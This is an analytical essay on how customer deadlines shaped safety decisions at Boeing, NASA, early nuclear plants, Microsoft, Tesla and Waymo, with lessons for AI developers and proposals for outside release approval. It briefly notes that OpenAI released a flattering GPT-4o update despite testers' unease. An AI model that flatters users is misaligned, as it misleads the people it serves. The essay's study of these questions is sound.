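Airlines began ordering the 777X, a large long-haul aircraft, in 2013 and expected the first deliveries in 2020. Lufthansa, which is due to receive the first one, now has to keep its old Airbus A340-300s in service until the summer of 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. Emirates does not expect its first 777X until the end of 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. These customers have waited much longer than any firm has waited for an AI model, and Boeing took a $4.9bn charge in 2025 because of the delays.

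In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said some 777X tests might slip into 2027 because the engines still lacked certification, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. Some engine seals had worn out too soon. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported that GE Aerospace, which makes the engines, had begun delivering them with better seals in August, and that its finance chief was confident the problem would not delay the aircraft's entry into service in 2027. But Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that by late November certification was heading for another delay.

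Part of the explanation is that the aircraft was not ready. A worn seal is a visible, physical fault, and neither Boeing nor the airlines would gain from putting an unreliable engine into service. The FAA had also become much stricter after the MAX crashes. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification. The following May, the FAA refused to let Boeing begin the official certification flights of the 777X, partly because a test aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots. It did not allow them until July 2024.

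The airlines waiting for the 777X could put pressure on Boeing, but Boeing could not certify the plane itself. That is probably the main difference from the MAX, where Boeing's own employees had made many of the findings and the FAA had relied on what the company told it. The airlines also had a tolerable alternative, since an old A340 can still carry passengers even though it burns more fuel than a 777X. A support department that has dismissed half its staff may have no workable alternative.

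At least one buyer, Emirates, has become more demanding while waiting for the 777X. Boeing built some 777Xs years ago and must modify them before delivery. Emirates has said it will not accept the first ten built for it, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*. An airline that will fly an aircraft for 20 years has good reason to prefer a later, better one, even when it badly needs aircraft.

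Under a stricter regulator, the pressure remains, and some of it moves to the legislature. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, only in October 2026, after years of delay (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*). The 2020 law would have required a modern crew-alerting system in any airliner certified after December 2022. The MAX family has no such system, because the FAA had earlier accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. In 2022, Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10, for which it already had hundreds of orders. Congress then lifted the deadline but required Boeing to make other safety improvements.

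### Customers who planned around the Space Shuttle

NASA had always advertised the Shuttle as a way to make spaceflight routine and economical. The cost of each flight would fall as the number of flights rose, so NASA needed many customers. In July 1982 President Reagan declared the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civil government missions. The government let production of its older, uncrewed rockets run down, and engineers designed satellites and space probes to fit the Shuttle's cargo bay. Moving one to another rocket could require an expensive redesign, and a suitable rocket might not exist.

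NASA never came near the flight rate these plans depended on. The figures in the table come from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) and from NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

| Plan or estimate | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| An early plan | About 52 |
| NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Most that the two crew simulators could support | 12 to 15 |
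| Flights in 1985 | 9 |
| NASA's later estimate for 1994, with a replacement Shuttle | At most 14 |
| National Research Council's estimate for three Shuttles | 8 to 10 |

Even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. Some staff at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so technicians took parts from one Shuttle to repair another, and each removal risked damaging something. Before its last flight, Challenger needed about 300 parts, and 45 of them came from other Shuttles.

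Customers added to the strain by asking for different launch dates. NASA usually agreed, and it never charged them the penalties it was entitled to. When the owner of a Westar communications satellite asked to move its launch from December 1985 to March 1986, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights, including Challenger's last. Even this request for a later flight took time that the engineers needed for other work.

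After an engine fault stopped another flight on the launch pad, NASA moved a commercial satellite to the next flight to satisfy more customers. "We did that. We did not have to," a manager told the commission. The change delayed the next three or four flights.

The crowded schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger's last mission while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. When that Shuttle's boosters came back, inspectors found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, but too late for the formal review. AI developers that release a new model every few weeks may have the same difficulty if problems with one model appear only after they have settled the tests for the next.

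The closest example of relaxing safety requirements to meet a deadline was NASA's treatment of Centaur, a rocket stage that the Shuttle was to carry into orbit in May 1986 to send two probes towards Jupiter. If NASA missed the date, the probes would have to wait about a year for the planets to line up again. Centaur carried highly volatile fuel, which the crew would have to dump if they aborted the launch and returned. NASA granted several safety waivers and had others pending. It had planned safety improvements for a later military version but did not approve them for the first two Centaurs because of the rush.

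After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75m for operational and safety improvements to those two stages, and later cancelled the project. The commission said nobody would ever know whether the safety reviewers would have let the original version fly.

### The decision to launch Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because an O-ring had failed to seal a booster joint in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that they had done so to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

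This is the clearest statement in either inquiry that a supplier gave up a safety objection for a customer. But the customer was NASA, which bought Thiokol's boosters and operated the Shuttle, not a satellite owner waiting for a launch. NASA's own managers were pressing for the flight. The commission questioned everyone who played a key part in the decision, and all of them swore that nobody outside had pressed them to launch. It found no evidence that any of NASA's customers, or the White House, had intervened.

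The pressure from the Shuttle's customers was therefore indirect. The commission wrote that NASA's commitments to them had become a requirement to launch a certain number of flights a year, on time, and that this "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". This cautious wording fits the evidence. The inquiry documents the customers' dependence, NASA's commitments to them, and a loss of training time, spare parts and learning. It also documents that NASA managers pressured a supplier over the fatal decision, but it cannot show how much of that pressure came from the schedule.

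Other causes were at least as important. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the commission found that NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision and that nobody thought to invite one of them to the teleconference with Thiokol. O-rings had also been damaged on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual redefinition of abnormal results as normal "the normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her account, in which it grew out of a culture of production pressure, obedience to superiors and rule-following.

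After the accident, the government stopped using the Shuttle to launch most commercial satellites and went back to buying uncrewed rockets. Fewer customers could then press for a Shuttle flight, and many had another way into space.

### Columbia and the space station deadline

The Shuttle still had one very demanding customer, the International Space Station program, which could not expand the station without it. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would bring the station's costs and schedule under control. It aimed to launch Node 2, a connecting module, on 19 February 2004. This would complete the core of the American part of the station, and the European and Japanese laboratories would later attach to the module.

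Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's headquarters had been preoccupied with the February 2004 date. Managers had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to it, like the clock in Boeing's conference room.

Foam had also struck a booster on a flight in October 2002. NASA ordered a study but let two more Shuttles fly before it was due, and Columbia was the second. Stopping to fix the problem would have endangered the 2004 date. The board concluded that schedule pressure had begun to influence managers' decisions, including how they treated the foam. As with the O-rings, though, foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers might well have kept flying even without a deadline.

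Columbia is weaker evidence than Challenger for the claim about customers. The date came mainly from politicians who had lost patience with the station's costs, and the station belonged largely to NASA. The partners had built expensive laboratories that depended on the Shuttle, but there is little sign that they set the schedule. The case is more like an AI developer hurrying to keep a promise to its investors than one hurrying to serve a customer that has cut its staff.

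### Where the Shuttle differs from AI

NASA was the only launch provider for most American government payloads, so its customers faced extreme supplier lock-in. They could not punish a delay by leaving, but NASA was still under intense pressure because its budget and reputation depended on keeping its promises. This suggests that a developer could feel pressure even from customers who have nowhere else to go. But NASA was a public agency that had to justify the programme to Congress every year, whereas a company can more easily make locked-in customers wait.

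Each Shuttle launch was also a separate decision, and waiting a few days for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with the loss of the crew. Releasing an AI model exposes millions of people to it at once, though a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The engineers who objected to launching Challenger had physical evidence of a particular danger, damaged seals from earlier flights, and their managers still overruled them. AI testers often have less evidence. Some testers felt uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, and OpenAI released it anyway. A tester who asks for two more weeks to look for a danger that nobody has seen yet will find it even harder to persuade colleagues whose customers are waiting.

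## Reactors, Windows and self-driving cars sold ahead of the product

Buyers of early nuclear power plants, Windows upgrades and Tesla cars paid for products that did not exist yet, and in each case safety work could delay delivery. In the 1960s the American government let utilities build large reactors before anyone had properly tested the emergency cooling. Microsoft moved engineers to security work and delivered its next version of Windows years late. Tesla still has not delivered the self-driving cars it promised in 2016, but it has put an unfinished version on public roads and made drivers responsible for supervising it.

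### Reactors at a fixed price

Commercial reactors designed by Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) started up in 1960 with a capacity of about 250 megawatts (MW) each, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 650 MW plant from GE, to be built at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66m. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such offers as loss leaders. GE was prepared to lose a lot of money on the first plants to lead the market if other utilities followed, and Westinghouse made similar offers. The industry called these "turnkey" contracts because the manufacturer delivered a finished plant.

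At first, some utilities asked for bids on nuclear plants only to help them bargain with coal suppliers. Utilities ordered no commercial nuclear plants in 1964, but seven in 1965 and 20 in 1966, according to ANS's *New reports no old facts nuclear plant construction delay and cost*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts another 222,000 MW of orders in the 12 years after the first private order, equal to almost 900 plants of the 1960 size.

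The reactors also got bigger much faster than anyone gained experience running them. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, ordered reactors of more than 1,000 MW each. *Book Review*, an essay on Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, compares this to aircraft makers going straight to 100-seat airliners after the First World War.

Buyers knew little about what such plants would cost. Oyster Creek did not start commercial operation until December 1969, and the manufacturers absorbed any overruns on turnkey plants with little public discussion, as ANS notes. They later acknowledged trimming their prices to open up the market, according to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*. In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argued that manufacturers, utilities and officials had kept repeating one another's optimistic estimates before anyone had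 built a large plant. The manufacturers eventually stopped offering fixed prices because of their losses, which left later buyers and their electricity customers with the risk, as the free-market think tank AIER (2026) points out.

These orders were huge capability bets. A utility that ordered a large reactor instead of a coal plant was relying on a machine that nobody had yet run. If the reactor was late, the utility had to keep old plants running or buy electricity from neighbouring utilities.

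### The dispute over emergency cooling

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to approve every reactor, but Congress had also given it the job of promoting nuclear power. The wave of orders created a backlog of applications that soon made reviews longer, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while the caseload grew by about 600%, which left roughly a fifth as many people for each case. The average review for a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, which gave utilities fair reason to complain about delays.

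Larger reactors also created a new danger. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. In a small reactor, engineers expected the containment building to hold even a melted core, but by 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that the core of a 1,000 MW reactor might melt its way out. Public safety then depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water if a main pipe broke, and nobody had tested such a system at anything near full scale.

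The AEC asked manufacturers for better cooling systems but kept issuing permits. Its planned realistic test, in a reactor in Idaho, fell far behind schedule, partly because the commission cared more about developing a new type, the breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971 engineers tried emergency cooling in a small model instead. About 90% of the water missed the core and ran out through the simulated break in the pipe. This gave the AEC much less reason to assume that real systems would work, although it did not show that they would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in important ways.

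The commission wanted to settle the matter quickly, without a public debate that might hinder further orders. In June 1971 it issued interim rules and went on licensing. Opponents forced a public hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the rules. In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules, for instance by lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

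Engineers did not test emergency cooling in the Idaho reactor with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when it worked better than they had predicted. The AEC could not have known that in 1971, and by then utilities had been running large reactors for years. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down, and about half the core melted.

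Customers' orders were part of the reason the safety work was delayed. But the regulator, the AEC, allowed the delay, which is different from GE or Westinghouse skipping a test to meet a customer's schedule. The AEC had also wanted nuclear power to succeed since the 1950s, long before utilities were ordering reactors by the dozen, so it might have been just as reluctant to stop licensing with fewer orders.

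### Tighter rules and cancelled plants

Congress ended the AEC's double role in 1974 by giving its regulatory work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examined whether the stricter regime made plants safer. It found that a plant whose operating licence took 10% longer to review could expect about 4% fewer reportable safety events a month. If the same relationship held over larger changes, doubling the review time would mean about 24% fewer. The correlation may not be causal, because newer plants may have had both longer reviews and better designs. But reviewers may also have spent longest on the most worrying plants, which would make the estimate too low. Most reportable events are minor, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of meltdowns.

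Nuclear plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, according to the Congressional Budget Office. AIER blames activist regulation for much of the overruns and delay. New rules did add to the cost, but some of that expense came from settling safety questions late. A utility that learns about a requirement when a plant is half built has to tear out pipes while paying interest on everything it has already spent, whereas it could have just changed a drawing if it had known before pouring the concrete.

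Utilities eventually cancelled nearly half of the reactors they had ordered. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so they would probably have dropped many of the plants even if the rules had never changed. By the end of the 1970s they had stopped ordering reactors.

### Windows upgrades paid for in advance

In 2001, Microsoft introduced Software Assurance, which let business customers pay for future upgrades in instalments. They were entitled to every new version of a product released during their agreement, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to pay reparations for Vista Office delays*. Three years of cover cost 87% of the price of a new licence, according to International Business Times' *Software Assurance punishes some loyal Microsoft customers, encourages others to skip upgrades*.

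A customer therefore saved 13% of the price of a licence if one new version arrived within three years, and paid 87% without getting an upgrade if none did. Renewing for another three years brought the total to 174%, so a customer that got its upgrade in the second term paid 74% more than one that had waited and bought a licence. Even a customer that always upgraded at once should have bought an agreement for the upgrade only if it was at least 87% sure that a new version would arrive in time. The agreements had other benefits, such as training vouchers and a way to spread payments, but Microsoft (2006) put "New Version Rights" near the front of its customer guide.

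The next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn and later sold as Vista, missed the first round of agreements completely:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Microsoft released Windows XP and expected to follow it with Longhorn in about two years |
| January 2002 | Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff to put security ahead of new features |
| July 2002 | Deadline for many existing customers to join Software Assurance on favourable terms |
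| August 2003 | The Blaster worm spread through Windows computers around the world |
| August 2004 | Microsoft released XP Service Pack 2, a free security update, and scaled back Longhorn |
| Mid-2005 | Three-year agreements signed in 2002 ran out |
| November 2006 | Business customers got Vista |
| January 2007 | Vista went on general sale |

After Blaster, Microsoft moved many Windows engineers from Longhorn to Service Pack 2, which turned on a firewall by default and made several common kinds of attack harder. That probably explains about a year of Longhorn's delay. But Longhorn was also far too ambitious, and would have been late even without the security work. In 2004 Microsoft dropped one of its main features, a new way of storing files, and restarted much of the work from a more stable version of Windows.

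Customers complained, mostly about money. eWeek's *Users Balk at Software Assurance* reported that many large companies were expected to let their agreements lapse and pay full price for later upgrades, and that the rest were expected to bargain much harder. In CRN's *Vista, Office Delays Into '07 Could Impact Software Assurance Customers*, a Microsoft partner in New York said that customers didn't mind the possible delay but would be upset if they had to sign up again for upgrades they felt they had already bought. In August 2006 eWeek reported that Microsoft planned to compensate some customers who had missed out, but Microsoft quickly issued corrections, according to Braden (2006) in *SA 'Reparations' vs 'Incentives'*.

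These customers had paid in advance, but few had made a capability bet. They still had XP, which worked, and they had not laid anyone off in expectation of Vista. The delay wasted part of their licence fee but otherwise changed little for them.

Some customers even wanted the security work to slow down. Service Pack 2 was free and protected them, but installing it in a hurry could disrupt their work because it stopped some older business software from working. Microsoft let companies block its automatic installation for several months while they tested it.

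### Did captive customers make the delay affordable?

One explanation for Microsoft's patience is that its customers could not easily leave. More than 90% of personal computers ran Windows, and a company that switched would have had to replace most of its software and retrain its staff. Software Assurance customers had already paid. Microsoft earned most of its Windows revenue from computer makers, who had to keep buying XP until it released a newer version.

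The renewal dates fit this explanation. The first agreements ran out in mid-2005, and Microsoft spent much of the time before then on a free update. If it had been worried about losing committed customers, it would have tried hard to release Longhorn before those agreements ended. Microsoft may have misjudged how long Longhorn would take, but it knew by the summer of 2004 that it would miss that date.

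Microsoft had strong rivals in databases, including Oracle and IBM, so if captive customers were the main reason for late products, its database upgrade should have come out closer to schedule. But it was also years late, and some customers' agreements ran out before it arrived. This suggests that Microsoft was bad at predicting when large projects would be finished. The comparison is imperfect because moving a company's data to another supplier is also expensive.

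A bigger problem is that having captive customers doesn't explain why Microsoft used the time for security. Microsoft dominated personal computing throughout the 1990s and its customers were just as captive then, yet it shipped new features quickly and its products had serious security flaws. By 2003, however, worms were shutting down offices, and the affected companies were blaming Microsoft. Lock-in reduced what Microsoft lost by delaying, but complaints from customers who had been harmed gave it a reason to do the work.

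Vista got more testing time than an early 2006 release would have allowed. Directions on Microsoft (2006), a firm that analyses the company, noted that a preview with all the planned features had appeared only that February, and that some of the features, including a new security control, needed a lot of compatibility testing. Many businesses still disliked Vista so much that they kept XP until Windows 7 came out in 2009.

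### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In October 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere without human attention, and lacked only the software. Tesla later told buyers of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) option on its website that the car would make short and long trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat, and would probably be at least twice as safe as an average human driver. Tesla has charged up to $15,000 for the option.

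Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in June for David Waller, a Tesla owner in Kentucky, collects many of these statements. Its claims about Tesla's motives are allegations, but the statements come from recorded calls and archived web pages. Waller paid $7,000 for FSD in June 2020, when Musk was saying owners' cars could start earning money as driverless taxis by the end of that year.

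Tesla has delivered a system that can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. In April 2026 Musk said that cars with the Hardware 3 computer, which Waller's generation of cars uses, could not drive themselves unsupervised. He said Tesla would offer to replace the computer and cameras, and that this work would need small factories in large cities. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, Tesla answered several shareholders' questions on its quarterly earnings call in October but passed over a popular one about when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether the upgrade was free.

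Tesla gave a new date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, around the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that this applies only to cars whose owners add them to Tesla's taxi fleet, which operates within fixed areas. Someone who bought FSD in 2016 to be driven across the country would still be waiting more than ten years later.

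Most FSD buyers, like Software Assurance customers, lose money from a delay but can carry on as before, because they still have a car to drive. An owner who bought the car to run as a taxi has made something closer to a capability bet.

### Whether advance payments made Tesla less careful

Tesla first gave a test version of city-street FSD to a small group of drivers in October 2020. It later added more owners whom the car's software rated as careful drivers. In November 2022 it dropped that condition and opened the test version to everyone in North America who had bought the option. Tesla could then count the feature as delivered, so it recorded $324m of revenue that quarter from money customers had paid earlier, equal to about 8% of its operating profit.

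Three months later, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could behave dangerously at junctions, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, because its simpler driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. It fixed both problems with software updates, without taking the cars back.

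This sequence fits the claim about customers more closely than anything in the public record of AI releases. Customers had paid for a product that did not exist, and Tesla earned money by releasing it more widely, which it did by removing a safety condition. Nobody has shown that Tesla removed the condition for the revenue, however. It also wanted more driving data to improve the software, and it had been relaxing the condition in stages for a year. Some of the behaviour that led to the recall might have remained after several more months of testing.

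There is also good evidence against the claim. Hundreds of thousands of people had paid Tesla for cars that drive themselves, yet for a decade it has refused to let those cars drive unsupervised. The supervised version let Tesla give customers something while leaving them responsible for the driving, and it didn't require permission. By August 2025 Tesla had not applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California, the first step towards approval of full self-driving there, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025).

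The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after a product is on the road. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million cars with FSD over 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by China's state news agency, 新华社.

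Another investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reported that NHTSA has demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla stopped fitting radar to its main models in 2021, reportedly over the objections of engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. NHTSA is also asking why Tesla later changed the warning that FSD is having trouble from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the document says what its title suggests, it may show that Tesla knew about the danger, but not necessarily that it was hurrying to satisfy owners, since leaving out radar also saves money.

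### Who gets hurt, and who can sue

Some of the people harmed never bought a Tesla. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, and that the company's own data showed its driver assistance was engaged. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found more such cases in federal records, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

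Autopilot can be engaged during a crash it did not cause. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Tesla's redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to distinguish crashes caused by the software from those caused by the driver.

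Tesla owners who want their money back have had little success. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of California buyers sue as a group, reasoning that most had probably seen Tesla's claim about its hardware (Insurance Journal, 2025). An appeals court reversed her decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

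Two weeks later, a court in Seoul rejected a demand for refunds by 88 owners. According to Colliander (2026) in *Domstol*, the court held that the package had never promised cars that needed no human involvement, and that Tesla had already delivered parts of the package. An individual owner can still sue, but few people will pay a lawyer for years to recover $7,000. A developer that promises a future AI model in speeches rather than contracts would probably face even less legal risk from its customers.

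In February 2026 Tesla stopped selling FSD for a single payment and now rents it by the month. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Subscribers can cancel if they are disappointed, so Tesla has to keep improving the current software. That gives customers more influence, but they could just as easily use it to ask for fewer nagging alerts as for fewer crashes.

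Tesla's own driverless taxis are at an earlier stage. On 3 September 2026 the company put the first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, including whether it had treated some of the standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Because these cars have no driver, Tesla will find it harder to pass on responsibility for a crash.

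### Waymo sells rides

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells taxi rides in driverless cars. Its customers pay for a trip the car can already make. The company tested on freeways for years before it began taking passengers there in November 2025.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it until Waymo fixed the problem. The same day, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

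Waymo lost some fares during the pause, but it owed no refunds, and no passenger had paid years ahead for freeway trips. Riders could take a slower route or call another taxi. Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A company can withdraw part of a service much more easily when customers have not planned around it.

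Waymo's caution had limits, though. The company had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes and resumed in late July, but the DMV found that its cars were still entering construction zones. Either the fix was inadequate or Waymo had not tested it enough. Waymo made this mistake even though its passengers had not bet on future capabilities, and in California the regulator, not the company, ended the service.

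The decision to stop in other states is better evidence that Waymo's way of selling makes it easier for the company to be cautious, but Waymo may also have wanted to avoid similar bans there and protect its safety record. By its own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. AI developers have the same difficulty, since a good record with one model may not carry over to the next.

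### What separates the four companies' customers

| | Cost of switching | Ready rival | Who controlled release | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Very high once building began | Coal plants and other reactor makers | The AEC, which also promoted nuclear power | Electricity customers paid for overruns, and neighbours faced the risk of accidents |
| Windows | Very high | Hardly any | Microsoft | Mostly Windows users |
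| Tesla FSD | High, since the owner has paid and bought the car | Other carmakers, for the next car | Tesla, with NHTSA acting afterwards | Drivers and other people on the road |
| Waymo | Almost none | Taxis and other ride services | Waymo and, in California, the DMV | Passengers and other people on the road |

In the earlier worked example, a capability bet only affected which customers left if switching costs were neither very low nor very high. Most buyers of reactors, Windows and FSD faced higher switching costs than that, and Waymo's passengers face lower ones. So none of these cases shows how a developer behaves when its committed customers are barely able to leave, which is when their bets should matter most.

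Microsoft's customers and the utilities both faced high switching costs, but Microsoft delayed its product for security, while the AEC allowed construction to proceed ahead of the tests. Microsoft may have found it easier to delay because it had no rival. GE and Westinghouse were competing with each other and with coal, and a long halt in licensing would have sent utilities back to coal.

Who was harmed seems to matter at least as much. Worms disrupted the same companies that bought Windows, and those companies told Microsoft. Most people living near a planned reactor had no contract with GE, and a 1957 law capped total compensation for an accident at $560m, of which the government would have paid $500m. In 1965 the AEC chose not to publish a study in which the worst-case accident at a large reactor caused tens of thousands of deaths. Someone killed by an oncoming Tesla may have had no dealings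 with the company, although the family can sue. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243m over a 2019 crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car. Refunding 35,000 owners who paid $7,000 each would cost Tesla about the same.

Independent regulators also made a difference, mainly when they could stop a product quickly. California's DMV acted within a week of the freeway incidents. NHTSA's investigations have taken years, and the AEC had too much invested in the success of nuclear power to order a halt.

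Frontier developers have close rivals, as GE did, and mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready, as Tesla does. They have a commercial reason to fix errors that hurt their customers, much as Microsoft did when worms attacked Windows, but less reason to prevent misuse that mainly hurts outsiders.

Tesla could offer impatient customers an unfinished product because every car still had a driver. AI developers often rely on a similar safeguard when they tell customers to have a person check a model's work. A firm that has kept its staff can use a model this way before it is fully reliable, but a firm that has already dismissed the people who would check the work cannot.

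## Ways to keep customers' deadlines out of safety decisions

Frontier developers set most of their own release requirements, so a developer with impatient customers can relax them. The most direct remedy is to require approval from someone outside the company before a model is released. Customers would still bet on future capabilities and lose money when a model came late, and the developer would still feel the pressure, but it could no longer respond by relaxing the requirements for approval. Other remedies reduce the pressure by making a delay less costly to the developer or the customer.

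### An outside gate

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the United States treat frontier models much as it treats airliners. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk from one or more of these dangers. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

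In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should also be able to block the training and internal use of a model. Lifland supports this. He expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but he thinks the proposal is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Congress has enacted neither plan, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington.

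Outside approval works much better if the reviewer does its own checking, as the FAA did with the 777X but largely failed to do with the MAX. If developers could choose among private testers, a tester known for asking for another month would get less work. The government could avoid this by assigning a tester to each model.

But the government is also a customer. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on Claude, and the power to block Anthropic's next model would have given officials another way to threaten the company. Officials might also rush the approval of a model their own agencies were waiting for. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and licensed reactors. Giving this power to an agency that neither buys nor promotes AI would be safer.

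### Drug reviews with a deadline

Pressure from people waiting for a product can reach an outside reviewer too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Until 1992, the FDA had no time limit for its reviews. Drug companies and patients' groups wanted faster decisions, so Congress passed a law that had companies pay fees to the FDA. In return, the agency aimed to review 90% of applications within six months for the most important drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

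Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. An important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. No such peak existed before the law. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after the deadline moved there.

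There is more dispute about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They checked whether the drugs later had severe safety problems, meaning withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The odds ratios below are calculated from the rounded percentages, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

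| | Problems in drugs approved just before a deadline | Problems in other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected figures | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of 226 others, so a few mistakes could change the result a lot. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings, but said the FDA had also missed many.

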